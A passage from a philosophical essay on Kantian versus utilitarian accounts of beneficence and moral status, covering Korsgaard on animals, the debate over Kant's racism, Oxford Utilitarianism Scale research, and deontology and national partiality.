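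Kantians could also change what the status depends on. Oliver Sensen argues that respect for all human beings is part of what it is to be a rational agent, and does not depend on any property of the people we respect. Ruth is then owed respect whatever capacities she lacks. But Sensen needs some other way to explain why we owe this respect to her and not to the hens. Korsgaard's own revision gives moral standing to any being for whom things can be good or bad. On this view, we shouldn't slap Ruth because it is bad for *her*, which is the right reason. But Kantians would then have to give the hens moral standing too, and might still leave out an infant who will never be conscious.

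Utilitarians include Ruth from the start, but they may not give her what her sister would get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* mentions a method of allocating scarce healthcare that discounts the life-years of disabled people to reflect their supposedly lower quality of life. The method's defenders insist it is compatible with equal moral status. But if both sisters needed the same scarce drug, Ruth's sister could get it every time because of the discount. A maximizer who accepts the estimate of quality has to accept this result, but a Kantian who has found a way to include Ruth need not, because in Kantian ethics everyone who has dignity has it equally.

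Most disabled people plainly have moral status by Kant's standard, and they tend to complain about how others help them. A blind woman may prefer to find the next conference session by herself, and a deaf man may not want anyone to buy him cochlear implants. Kantians who write about disability, such as Adam Cureton, use Kant's demand for respect to explain what is wrong with imposing such favours. They also warn against mistaking a strict duty for an optional kindness. For example, someone who owes wheelchair users a ramp is not free to give the money to famine relief instead.

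### Kant's indirect duties and the sheep

*Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard, 2005) opens with a quotation from Kant's essay on the beginnings of human history, in which Kant imagines the first man to tell a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use. From then on, the man saw animals as means to whatever ends he pleased, and no longer as fellow creatures. Yet Kant also told his students that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves". He combines these views by making our duties about animals indirect (6:442). We have a duty not to be cruel to a dog, but we owe that duty to ourselves, because cruelty to animals makes us less capable of virtue towards people.

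Korsgaard thinks this explanation is incoherent. If kicking dogs makes a man more likely to hurt people, while kicking footballs does not, that is presumably because a dog's pain is much like a person's. But if dogs are enough like us to be victims of cruelty, then whatever is wrong with cruelty to people is also wrong with cruelty to dogs. A defender of Kant could treat the link as a mere fact of psychology, like the effect of alcohol on temper. That would make the explanation coherent, but it would also imply that a man whose temper was unaffected does nothing wrong by kicking his dog.

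Kant's exclusion of animals may not follow from his principles. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) distinguishes "Kant the man" from "Kantianism the theory", and notes that chimpanzees and bonobos can represent themselves and others and communicate with symbols about as well as a human child. Whether this makes them ends in themselves depends on what Kant means by "humanity", which is ambiguous. Some apes may well have humanity if it is the capacity to set and pursue ends, but they almost certainly don't if it is the capacity to legislate moral laws. Kant treats the two capacities as one because they occur together in normal adult human beings.

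### Korsgaard's argument for animals

Korsgaard wants to include every sentient animal, clever or not. Her argument, which she developed at length in the book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), starts from Kant's claim that people necessarily regard themselves as ends in themselves:

1. In acting rationally, I regard myself as an end in itself.
2. This has an active side, on which I make laws for myself and others through my choices.
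3. It also has a passive side, on which my good is absolutely valuable and worth pursuing.
4. The ground of the passive side is simply that things can be good or bad for me.
5. Things can be good or bad for the other animals as well.
6. I must therefore treat their good as absolutely valuable too.

The fourth step is the most important, and an ordinary case supports it. When a woman goes to the dentist with toothache, her pain matters because it is bad for her, and she doesn't think its importance comes from her ability to give moral laws. Her dog's toothache is bad for the dog in much the same way.

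Korsgaard thinks Kant's best reason for excluding animals is that moral laws come from beings who legislate for one another, which animals can't do. She replies that laws can protect those who have no part in making them. The universal-law test gives animals much less protection, since a farmer can will that everyone keep hens in cages without any risk of ending up in one. *Fellow Creatures*, a review of Korsgaard's book of the same name, criticizes her for not pursuing the tension she recognizes between this test and our obligations to animals.

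*Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) objects that something can be "recognized as good by everyone" in two senses. Everyone may agree that treatment is good for anyone in the woman's position, but it doesn't follow that her treatment is part of a shared good that everyone has reason to pursue. Korsgaard's argument about other people faced the same objection, since my reason to practise the oboe gave me no reason to pay for someone else's lessons. Sebo's (2019) review of *Fellow Creatures* describes the new argument as extending the old one from valuing all rational beings to valuing all sentient ones. If so, a Kantian who relies on Korsgaard for the duty to help strangers can't use this objection to exclude the hens. Kantians who base the duty on mutual lawgiving can still exclude the hens, but their view also excludes Ruth.

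Korsgaard counts the same beings as the utilitarians do, but she doesn't share their way of comparing them. She holds that whatever is good must be good *for* someone, and that there is no point of view from which to rank the creatures for whom things are good. Sidgwick needed such a point of view, which he called "the point of view of the universe". Korsgaard concludes that we can't add up goods across different creatures. She also holds that a creature's good is to function well, and that pleasure is part of that good but not the whole of it.

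On Korsgaard's view, the donor can't reason that several thousand hens have more welfare at stake than one child with malaria, or that the child is more important. She offers no other way to compare them, which leaves him free to follow his commitments but gives him very little help if he has none.

Beneficence towards wild animals raises a stranger problem, because lions eat gazelles and nobody can further the ends of both. Korsgaard reports that utilitarian defenders of animals think we ought to eliminate predation if we knew how. We would then have to control the breeding of prey as well, and the wild would become a kind of farm. She objects that changing an animal's nature so extensively replaces it with a different animal instead of benefiting it, and she compares the scheme to gentrification. She admits that we can't treat all animals as our moral standards require, which is a large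 concession for a theory of what we owe to every sentient being. She still concludes that we should not eat animals or experiment on them, and that we may keep pets only if this is compatible with the animals' good.

### Kant on race

In 1788, three years after the *Groundwork*, Kant published an essay that ranked human races by ability. He wrote that Africans and Indians lacked a drive to activity, and that Native Americans were incapable of any culture and stood lowest. Kleingeld (2007), in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race*, shows that Kant put white people at the top and, in the same essay, cited with approval an argument against freeing slaves.

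Some of Kant's contemporaries rejected these opinions. Johann Gottfried Herder had attacked his concept of race, and Georg Forster, who had sailed around the world with Captain Cook, had condemned slavery in an essay directed at Kant. *Kant and Slavery* (Lu-Adler, 2022) recounts that Forster asked whether the thought that Black people are our brothers had ever made a slave driver lower his whip. Kant replied to the essay but avoided the question. He cited an argument by James Tobin, a merchant whom Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, a formerly enslaved writer, had already answered in 1787.

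In *Kant and Race, Redux*, Charles Mills doubts that anyone as intelligent as Kant could have missed such a flagrant contradiction between his moral principles and his views on race. He concludes that Kant was consistent because he never meant his principles to apply to everyone. On this reading, "persons" meant white people, and everyone else was a "sub-person", an inferior human being who did not qualify for full moral treatment.

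Kleingeld answers that Kant defines persons by their reason and explicitly includes human beings among the rational beings who are ends in themselves. Kant also plainly regarded all races as human, and wrote in a 1785 essay that human beings do not differ in the properties essential to the species. Kleingeld therefore thinks that Kant contradicted himself. Her reading fits the wording of his principle better than Mills's does. Mills's reading more easily explains how Kant could write that principle and accept slavery, but intelligent people have often failed to apply their principles to those they look down on.

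Lu-Adler tries to remove the contradiction in a different way, arguing in *Kant, Race, and Racism* that the *Groundwork* considers human beings purely as rational, whereas the racial claims concern embodied people in particular places, so the two can't conflict. Kleingeld (2024), in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, objects that purely rational beings would never need commands, because they would have no desires to resist. This objection seems decisive, since Kant's borrower, who is tempted to lie because he needs money, is obviously an embodied human being.

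It is harder to tell whether Kant changed his mind. Kleingeld finds the hierarchy in Kant's lectures as late as 1793–94 and argues that he had dropped it by *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). There Kant introduces a "cosmopolitan right" that protects people on every continent, and he denounces European states for conquering countries whose inhabitants they "counted as nothing". In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he requires settlers to make honest treaties with the inhabitants. He also rejects the argument that colonization's civilizing effects justify it, the kind of argument a consequentialist would have to consider.

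Lu-Adler is unpersuaded, pointing out that Kant never retracted the hierarchy and that reprints of his race essays up to 1799 left the offensive passages unchanged. She reads the remarks on slavery in *The Metaphysics of Morals* as mostly about whether someone can sign away his own freedom by contract, and the mention of enslaved people worked to death by their masters on the Caribbean "Sugar Islands" as a warning about labour contracts in Europe. She thinks Kant came to disapprove of the slave trade because it fuelled wars between European powers. In *Kant, the Political Economy of Colonial Slavery, and Racial Capitalism* (2026), she still holds that he refrained from calling colonial slavery an unjust institution.

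Part of this dispute concerns one line in Kant's drafts, which says that the slave trade violates the hospitality of Black peoples and becomes worse "for Europe" through its consequences. Lu-Adler takes Kant to be worried about harm to Europe. Kleingeld replies that the consequences Kant then lists are things Europe *does*, such as drowning masses of people and leaving whole peoples to starve. She also notes that opponents of slavery often added arguments from self-interest to persuade readers who were unmoved by the moral ones.

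Kleingeld argues convincingly that Kant came to think colonial conquest wronged the people conquered. He writes about it too angrily to be concerned only with European peace. The evidence that he gave up his racial hierarchy is weaker, because it is mostly his silence on the subject, and one can oppose conquering people whom one still considers inferior. Louden once dismissed Kant's racism as "private prejudices" and now regrets the phrase. He despairs of finding any coherent account in the texts.

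Kant held that people of every race have a rational nature. If rational nature makes someone an end in itself, then nobody may own any of them. His claims about racial differences in talent and industry would not change this even if they were true, because dignity does not vary with either. The most dangerous of his claims was that some peoples "cannot govern themselves". Even if that were true, it would not justify owning them, because young children cannot govern themselves, and Kant counted them as persons whom not even their parents may treat as property.

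The principle is still easier to misapply than it looks, because somebody has to judge who is rational. Kant judged from a distance, using biased travel reports. Kleingeld warns against inferring from the Formula of Humanity that Kant condemned slavery when he wrote it. She also thinks that his racism affected which questions he found worth asking, and that deleting the racist sentences is therefore not enough to repair the theory. But the formula has helped people fight slavery and colonialism, and many of them knew little about Kant's views on race.

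In *Black Radical Kantianism*, Mills (2017) proposes a more thorough repair. He starts from a society that has treated white people as persons and Black people as sub-persons, and asks what respect for oneself and for others requires there. A Kantian who took up this question could not assume that all need arises by accident. If the same injustice made one family rich and another poor, Kant's doubt about whether gifts from the rich count as beneficence would apply to the first family's gifts to the second.

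## What psychologists measure as impartial beneficence

Psychologists have tried to measure how much people who have never read Kant or Sidgwick disagree about what they owe to strangers. For more than a decade, they mostly used cases like the footbridge. They recorded a "utilitarian" judgement if a volunteer said the bystander should push the stranger to save five people, and a "deontological" one if the volunteer said he should not.

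Joshua Greene, whose work has shaped much of this research, argues that people refuse to push because of a quick emotional reaction and approve of pushing when they reason more slowly. This account is favorable to utilitarians, but several studies then found that the people most willing to push also tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes this as puzzling, since utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone and psychopaths care only about themselves.

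Some psychologists argue that the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether to push one person to his death to save five others, tests only whether people accept instrumental harm, meaning harm to someone as a means to a greater good for others. Utilitarians accept it, but so might an egoist who sees nothing special about the rule against killing. Participants don't have to give anything up, and all six people at risk are strangers, so the answers can't show whether participants would make a sacrifice for a stranger or give a stranger's needs the same weight as a friend's. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people who approved of pushing were no more inclined than others, and sometimes less, to give money to poor countries or to treat foreigners and compatriots alike.

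Kahane and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incident from March 2017, when disability activists stopped Peter Singer from speaking by internet link to an effective altruism club at a Canadian university. Singer's arguments for giving to strangers had inspired the club's founders, but the activists objected to his support for killing some severely disabled infants. Singer's utilitarianism leads him to both views, but someone else could easily hold one without the other.

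### Nine statements

To measure the two attitudes separately, Kahane and colleagues collected 94 statements and asked eleven moral philosophers, including Singer and Shelly Kagan, how well each one distinguished utilitarians from other people. They then asked 960 volunteers to rate their agreement with each statement on a revised list of 77, using a scale from 1 to 7. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding statements that people tend to answer alike, produced four groups.

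The researchers dropped the group of statements about lying and promises, because hardly anyone thinks lying is always wrong. They also dropped a group about traditional morality, such as the belief that some consensual sexual acts are wrong, because rejecting such beliefs makes someone secular but not especially utilitarian. After further pruning, the remaining two groups became the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, with five statements on impartial beneficence and four on instrumental harm.

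The table paraphrases the five statements on impartial beneficence and gives their loadings in two samples. A loading measures how closely the answers to a statement follow what the five statements have in common, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Statement | Loading (960 people) | Loading (282 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One must give up a leg in an emergency if nothing else will save someone's life | 0.71 | 0.68 |
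| We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since one is enough to stay healthy | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| It is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when donating it would greatly help others | 0.56 | 0.57 |

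Agreeing with the four statements on instrumental harm means approving of harming an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others, torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds, letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more lives overall, and briefly using political oppression if nothing else will secure people's happiness.

In both samples, the statement about caring equally for everyone has the lowest loading of the five, and the statements about the leg and the kidney have the highest. The scale therefore seems to measure a belief in large personal sacrifices more than a refusal to favour one's friends. The researchers had tried two more statements about impartiality. One said that helping people in a faraway country is just as important as helping people in one's own neighbourhood. The other said that it would be better to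 save three strangers' children than one's own child. They removed both, mainly because answers to them did not fit closely enough with answers to the rest. This made the scale more consistent but left only one statement about impartiality between other people.

### What the scores go with

The two parts of the scale are almost independent. The correlation between them was only 0.04 among the 960 volunteers and 0.14 in a new sample of 282 (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation). Someone who thinks we should all give away our spare money is hardly more likely than anyone else to approve of torturing an innocent person to find a bomb.

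In the second sample, the two parts also correlated in opposite directions with some other traits. People who reported more empathic concern, meaning sympathy for others in trouble, tended to score higher on impartial beneficence (0.33) and lower on instrumental harm (−0.16). The pattern was similar for identification with all humanity, which measures how close people feel to human beings everywhere as well as to their own community and country (0.33 and −0.19). Psychopathy correlated with instrumental harm (0.30) but not significantly with impartial beneficence.

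The volunteers also imagined that they had received a $100 bonus and could give some of it to a charity working in poor countries. Those who scored higher on impartial beneficence said they would give more (a correlation of 0.40), while scores on instrumental harm were almost unrelated to the amount (0.03). Because the donations were hypothetical, this shows only that people's opinions about giving are fairly consistent with one another. Impartial beneficence is more weakly correlated with empathic concern (0.33), which can account for only about a ninth of the variation in scores.

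Neither part of the scale correlated with how much people enjoy hard thinking. Kahane and colleagues think this and the results on empathy fit the idea that impartial beneficence grows out of concern for others rather than reflection on how arbitrary it is to favour people nearby. They admit that correlations can't show causation, and that enjoying hard thinking isn't the same as being good at it.

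One result does not fit their division neatly. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence were also somewhat more tolerant of pushing someone off the footbridge. The researchers had not found this in their earlier study, and suggest that the difference may have arisen because the new questions asked what "Adam" should do instead of what "you" should.

Impartial beneficence is a minority view. The average score on the scale was about 3.7 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint, and only 16% of people in either sample scored 5 or more.

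The results were very different among 81 people working in moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students, whose scores on the two parts correlated at 0.75. Kahane and colleagues suggest that training in philosophy may teach people to connect the two attitudes, or that the subject may attract people who already hold both or neither. How the researchers recruited participants probably contributed too. They deliberately approached groups that leaned towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and groups that leaned against it, such as the conservative Anscombe Bioethics Centre. Sampling from both ends of a debate makes the opinions that divide the two sides look more tightly connected than they are among philosophers generally.

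Act utilitarians scored much higher than deontologists on both parts, and self-described Kantians scored lowest of all. Only four of the philosophers were Kantians, however, because 18 of the 22 deontologists chose "other forms of deontology" instead. Their scores therefore seem to be weak evidence against the idea that Kant's ethics requires impartial beneficence.

### Whether the scale measures anything distinctively utilitarian

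Mihailov accepts that the statements about instrumental harm divide utilitarians from Kantians, but he thinks the five on impartial beneficence do not. Only the one about caring equally for everyone concerns impartiality. The statements about giving up a leg, a kidney or money concern how much a person must sacrifice, and the remaining one concerns whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm. None of the five mentions producing the greatest total good.

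Kahane and colleagues concede most of this. They write that these statements largely concern self-sacrifice, and that the scale doesn't directly measure the belief that we must maximize. Testing for that belief, they say, would require asking whether people would sacrifice one person to save two, or twenty to save twenty-one. They also doubt that maximizing is a specifically moral tendency, because an egoist can calculate just as carefully for his own benefit.

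On self-sacrifice, Kahane and colleagues reply that for a utilitarian, favouring oneself and favouring one's friends are the same mistake, so a person who thinks she must give up a kidney is being impartial between herself and the patient. This is correct as an account of utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that the statements measure impartiality. A woman may agree with the one about the kidney because she is thinking of her brother. Kahane and colleagues themselves observe that people have died for their family, country or religion without being at all impartial. And an official who distributes food aid by need is impartial without sacrificing anything.

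As Mihailov notes, Kahane and colleagues accept that Kantianism may be radically impartial, but say that its impartiality does not aim to maximize everyone's well-being. He agrees, but replies that the scale's five statements do not express that aim either. This is his best argument, because if maximizing is what separates utilitarian impartiality from Kant's, a scale that leaves it out cannot distinguish a utilitarian from an impartial Kantian.

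He also thinks Kantian ethics fits the results on identification with all humanity better than utilitarianism does. People who identified more with all humanity tended to accept impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, as Kantians do. This is a good observation, but the correlations are modest, and many people combine the two attitudes without holding any ethical theory. The results show at most that the Kantian combination comes more naturally to ordinary people than the utilitarian one.

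Mihailov gives three reasons not to trust the Kantian philosophers' low scores:

- They described their own views, and since many were recruits from centres for applied ethics, they may have had in mind a popular version of Kant that is hostile to happiness.
- They rated the statements about beneficence alongside ones about torture and collateral damage, which may have turned opponents of utilitarianism against the whole scale.
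- The statement that equates failing to help with doing harm lowers the score of anyone who distinguishes the two, however impartial they are.

The first two are guesses, although the second would be easy to test by giving some philosophers only the five statements. The third is plainly right.

As a better test, Mihailov proposes asking experts on Kantian ethics how easily they could justify each of the five statements in Kantian terms. Researchers would leave out the statements about instrumental harm and would not add the answers into a single score. They could then see which statements Kantians reject and whether impartiality is part of the reason.

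### The five statements and Kant's text

Kant himself would very probably reject the test's statement about the kidney. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:423), he describes depriving oneself of an organ as partly murdering oneself, and one of his examples is giving away or selling a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth. He allows amputating a diseased limb to save one's own life, but a kidney donor gives up a healthy organ for someone else's benefit.

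Contemporary Kantians need not follow Kant here. A tooth is unlikely to save anyone's life, whereas a kidney can keep another rational being alive and leave the donor able to pursue her own ends. According to the statement, one kidney is also enough, so a potential donor can't refuse by appealing to her own true needs. But even without Kant's ban, beneficence remains an imperfect duty. A Kantian could admire the donor and still deny that everyone with two healthy kidneys ought to feel obliged to give one away.

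Kant's view of sacrificing a leg is harder to determine. He objects to self-mutilation because a person who disposes of himself as a mere means to some discretionary end degrades the humanity in his own person, but saving a life in an emergency hardly seems discretionary. In the same section he leaves open whether someone who goes to certain death to save his country has murdered himself, so he may have thought that a rescuer was allowed to sacrifice a leg. The statement, however, says that the rescuer *must* sacrifice it. Kant doesn't require people to give up their true needs for the happiness of others, and few needs seem truer than a leg. He never says that this changes when the other person's need is greater, as it may be when their life is at stake.

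The statement about equal care combines two claims, that people should care equally about everyone and that they should not favour those close to them. Kant agrees with the first if "care" means wishing people well, but rejects the second if "favour" means giving more help (6:452). A Kantian might therefore choose 4, the middle of the scale, without being undecided about either claim. The statement isn't quite utilitarian either, because it covers all human beings but leaves out other animals, such as hens.

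Kant rejects the claim that failing to help is just as wrong as harming. He holds that neglecting a duty of love wrongs nobody, whereas failing to show someone respect violates a claim they have on us (6:464). Even at Singer's pond, where there may be only one way to fulfil the duty to help, it does not follow that walking past the child is as bad as pushing her in. The statement is also flawed because someone who saw nothing wrong with either failing to help or harming could agree that they are equally wrong.

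The statement about spare money comes closest to Kant's view. "Money that one doesn't really need" sounds much like his idea of true needs, although lenient interpreters such as Hill would let a person keep some of that money in a given month.

Mihailov thinks that Kant asks for more than this, and cites a passage (6:454) that he reads as telling us to help others to a great extent. But Kant only sets an upper limit there, which is that we should stop spending our means on beneficence before we come to need other people's help ourselves. He doesn't tell anyone to go near that limit. Mihailov also quotes a note in which Kant says that one must set aside comforts and luxuries (20:151). Kant wrote it some twenty years before the *Groundwork*, and it concerns comforts that oppress other people.

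A philosopher who follows Kant closely might rate the leg item 2, the kidney item 1, the equal-care item 4, the item equating harming with failing to help 1, and the spare-money item 5. Her average would be 2.6, well below the average for ordinary people. If she dropped the ban on giving organs and raised her kidney rating to 4, her average would still be only 3.2.

So low scores among Kantians who understood Kant perfectly well would not be surprising. This counts against Mihailov's claim that Kant's ethics overlaps closely with what the scale measures. But it supports his criticism of the scale, because this philosopher loses most of her points on the statements about organs and omissions, and very few for favouring her friends. A high score doesn't make someone a utilitarian either. A devout Christian might agree with all five statements out of self-sacrificing love, without adding up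 benefits, and Kahane and colleagues found slightly higher scores among religious people.

Mihailov thinks the real division is one of method. Kant and the utilitarians use a supreme principle to correct ordinary opinion, whereas many contemporary deontologists test principles against their intuitions about cases, and those intuitions usually favour family and friends. This is partly right, but Kant also permits us to favour those close to us, so starting from a principle does not guarantee the kind of impartiality the scale measures.

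He recommends adding more statements about impartiality, including some that explicitly require maximizing, and making people choose between the greatest good and someone they love. Singer faced such a choice when his mother developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. He spent a considerable amount of money on nurses for her and said afterwards that it was perhaps more difficult than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother".

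Recent work has kept the original division. *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (2025) reports a Spanish adaptation in which both parts appeared again among 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrase, Grahlow and colleagues, 2025) validates a version in German. These translations show that people in several countries answer the statements in similar patterns, which is compatible with everything Mihailov says about what the statements mean.

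*Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others* (2025) more directly addresses whether people who endorse the principle are more impartial. As its title indicates, these people show more concern for others and spread it more evenly across their relationships. The paper still defines impartial beneficence as striving to maximize others' well-being, the definition Kantians would dispute.

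### How people judge someone who is impartial

In *Bleak House*, Charles Dickens mocked Mrs Jellyby, who devotes herself to a remote African tribe and neglects her own family. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 2,086 participants in total, that tested whether people think badly of real people who behave like her.

In the first study, participants read about a woman who chose between helping a relative and helping a larger number of strangers. In one version, an engineer could spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. In the other, a grandmother who had won $2,000 could pay to repair her grandson's car or to provide mosquito nets in poor countries. Participants learned what the woman chose and why, then rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

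Participants thought the woman who helped strangers was much less loyal than the one who helped her relative (4.64 against 6.55), and that she would make a worse friend (5.05 against 6.10) and a worse wife. Yet they judged the two women equally moral and thought the one who helped strangers would make a better president (5.13 against 4.53).

The later studies asked about a person who only gave an opinion on such a choice. Participants again rated the impartial person as less loyal and as a worse friend and spouse. The impartial person's advantage as a political leader reappeared in the second study but not in the third or fourth. In the fourth, participants rated the impartial person as slightly less moral, though more altruistic in their motives.

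Two of the studies included games played for real money. In the first game, participants could entrust up to 30 cents to another person, who would receive double and could return some of it. In the second, each player could gain by betraying the other, but both did better if both cooperated. Participants trusted an impartial person as much as a partial one in the first game, and were equally willing to cooperate with either in the second. But they entrusted less money to someone who approved of instrumental harm than to someone who rejected it, and fewer cooperated with that person (57% against 73%). People are evidently much warier of someone who might sacrifice them than of someone who might neglect them for a good cause.

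*The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer drawback. Its three experiments, with 1,378 participants recruited through a Chinese online platform, used a case very similar to Godwin's fire. A firefighter can bring only one more person out of a collapsing building, either his mother or a famous peace negotiator whose work could save many other lives. Participants learned which of the two their partner in a game thought the firefighter should save.

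In the first experiment, each participant had 100 tokens and could put some into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among four players. Participants put in 51.45 tokens on average when one of the other players favoured saving the negotiator, and 55.75 when that player favoured saving the mother. In the second and third experiments, participants had ten tokens to entrust to the partner alone, and the gap was proportionally wider. In the second, they entrusted an average of 4.39 tokens to a partner who would save the negotiator and 6.14 to one who would save the mother. In the third, the averages were 5.27 and 6.57. Participants also saw the partner who favoured the negotiator as less warm, though not less competent, and the difference in warmth accounted for much of the difference in trust.

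The third experiment also scored the participants themselves on the Oxford scale's five statements about beneficence. Those with low scores trusted the impartial partner less, but trust did not fall significantly among those with high scores. So impartial people may lose little or no trust among others who share their outlook.

Xu and colleagues found a loss of trust where Everett and colleagues did not, and the reason is unclear. The studies took place in different countries, but their cases were also very different. Xu and colleagues described a man who would let his own mother burn, which is more alarming than the case Everett and colleagues used, of a woman who won't pay for her grandson's car.

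In both sets of studies, the impartial person also gives a maximizer's reason. Everett and colleagues' characters appeal to producing the most happiness for the most people, and Xu and colleagues' partner says that saving more lives matters more than any duty to one's mother. A Kantian need not give either reason. She could tell her grandson that he can manage for a while without his car, that a child who catches malaria may die, and that the child matters as much as he does. Her grandson might take this explanation better, even though she would send the money to the same place.

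## Whether deontology encourages in-group favouritism

In-group favouritism means giving more weight to people because they belong to one's own group. Few people would blame a grandmother for looking after her own grandson first, but favouring a nation, a religion or a race is more worrying because such groups are large enough to do outsiders serious harm. One might naturally suspect deontology of encouraging in-group favouritism, since many deontologists believe that people have duties they owe only to members of their own groups.

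Suppose a rich country has bought vaccine for an epidemic and holds a referendum on exporting a third of it. Exporting those doses would prevent 3,000 deaths abroad, while keeping them would prevent 1,000 at home. One voter admits that exporting them would do more good, but she votes to keep them because she thinks she owes it to her country.

The claim that deontology encourages in-group favouritism could mean three things. Some deontological theories might require a voter to favour her own group, people who think in terms of duty might tend to favour their own group whatever the theories require, or Kant's ethics in particular might encourage favouritism. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. For example, a survey could show how voters think, but we would have to study Kant's texts to learn what his principles imply.

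### Duties to one's own people

In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling list W. D. Ross's basic duties as keeping promises, gratitude, making amends, not harming others and doing good. Ross thought that none of these always outweighs the rest, and that we recognize them by comparing cases. If I could give the same help to either of two people but had promised it to one, the promise would make it right to choose that person.

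Duties like these are agent-relative, so I must care for my family and you must care for yours. A consequentialist may agree that parental care is valuable, but would have me neglect my own children if that increased the total care that parents give. McNaughton and Rawling think this overlooks the ties between particular people. A friend whom I betray has a complaint against me that nobody else has, and it doesn't depend on how valuable friendship is in general.

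Ross's list doesn't include compatriots, so the voter would have to appeal to something like gratitude. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher of the same period, gives her more direct support. He thought that common sense accepts what he called self-referential altruism, which requires people to care about the good of others, but to a degree that depends on how those others are related to them. Parents, children, friends, benefactors and fellow countrymen all have stronger claims than strangers. This describes well what many people believe, but it doesn't explain why sharing a country should matter if sharing a race should not.

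Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or favouring one's race. He thinks the answer depends on which relations make it appropriate to care more about some people, and he emphasizes a shared history of doing good or suffering together. A couple who have nursed each other through illness have such a history. Citizens who have built a health service or lived through an occupation also have one, to a lesser degree, whereas people of the same race need not have done anything together.

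This is the best case for the voter, because it appeals to something that citizens often have and members of a race, as such, do not. It may also explain why solidarity among persecuted people seems less objectionable than other kinds of racial solidarity. But citizenship is a poor guide to who shares in a country's history. A newborn citizen has no share in it, and a citizen who has always lived abroad has less than a foreign engineer who spent ten years building the country's hospitals.

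McMahan is more sceptical in *The Limits of National Partiality*. He mentions experiments in which people learned that they belonged to a group that overestimated the number of dots on a screen. This was enough to make them favour other members, so feeling drawn to one's own group is no evidence that the group matters morally.

McMahan thinks racists face a dilemma. If they favour people who share their skin colour for that reason alone, the similarity is real but obviously trivial. If they favour them for a superior character that the colour supposedly indicates, the similarity isn't real, since no race has a character that all its members share. Appeals to national character have much the same fault, although a common upbringing makes some similarities more likely. Even real similarities could at most permit favouritism. Two philosophers who both love rational argument may perhaps favour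 each other a little, but if they were obliged to, either could escape the obligation by ceasing to love rational argument.

McMahan does accept that members of a nation have some duties to one another. Fair play requires people who benefit from a cooperative activity to do their part. Members also owe gratitude to the nation as a whole, which over many generations has given them a language, institutions and a culture. They sometimes fulfil this second duty by benefiting individual compatriots.

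McMahan also argues that partiality has limits even within families. A parent who cannot save everyone may save her own child rather than two children she doesn't know, but she may not kill an innocent child whose organs would save her own two. He expects the limits to be stricter between compatriots because the relation is weaker. The voter isn't killing anyone, so her choice is more like the first parent's, but McMahan doesn't say how many foreign lives a compatriot's life may outweigh. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, proposes a different limit. He argues that shared nationality, like some other relationships, gives people reasons for partiality only in particular contexts or for particular goods. A colleague, for example, might have a special claim on my help with a deadline but none on my kidney. The voter would then have to show that vaccines are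 among the goods that compatriots should provide for one another first.

In *Is Patriotism Immoral?*, Arneson (2013) examines recent arguments for a duty to favour one's own nation and finds none of them convincing. He suggests considering cosmopolitanism instead, the view that national borders have no moral significance in themselves. The argument from gratitude illustrates why one might agree. The voter also has many foreigners to thank, including some of the scientists behind her vaccine, and gratitude to a benefactor does not normally require letting other people die. The argument from fair play gives her a stronger case, since her compatriots paid for the vaccine together. But foreign residents who pay taxes also helped to buy it, so the argument supports favouring contributors rather than compatriots.

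Some deontological theories require people to favour their compatriots, though the more careful of these seem to require only a little favouritism, and other deontological theories may require none. McNaughton and Rawling note that some Kantians accept constraints on harming people but leave less room for special obligations.

One of the strongest defences of national loyalty comes from outside the Kantian tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), Alasdair MacIntyre holds that people can learn morality only as members of a particular community, and that patriotism is therefore a central virtue. He concedes that patriotism may require someone to support a national enterprise that is not in the best interests of mankind. He contrasts this position with the liberal commitment to universal principles, so Kant's followers could hardly share his view.

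### What people feel they owe their nation

The psychologists Baron, Ritov and Greene (2013), in *The Duty to Support Nationalistic Policies*, found that citizens feel a duty to support policies that are good for their own country, even when they expect the overall results to be worse once outsiders are counted. (This is Jonathan Baron, not the Kantian philosopher Marcia Baron.) Participants also expected to follow this duty rather than violate it for better overall results. Self-interest alone did not seem to explain these answers. Asked for reasons, many participants said that they should help their fellow citizens before others and that they owed their nation something for what it had done for them. Believing in an obligation to help fellow citizens was the strongest predictor of feeling the duty.

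The participants' reasons are very close to Broad's and McMahan's, so common-sense deontology describes these people fairly well. But the study doesn't establish that they favour their nation because they think in terms of duty. They might favour it for other reasons and experience this as a duty.

One of the experiments compared Israeli and Palestinian students. The students' own group affected both what they saw as their duty and which results they thought would be best overall. Their differences about results did not explain their differences about duty. Group loyalty can therefore influence judgements about consequences as well as duty, so a student who ignored duty and aimed only at the best results might still have favoured her own side.

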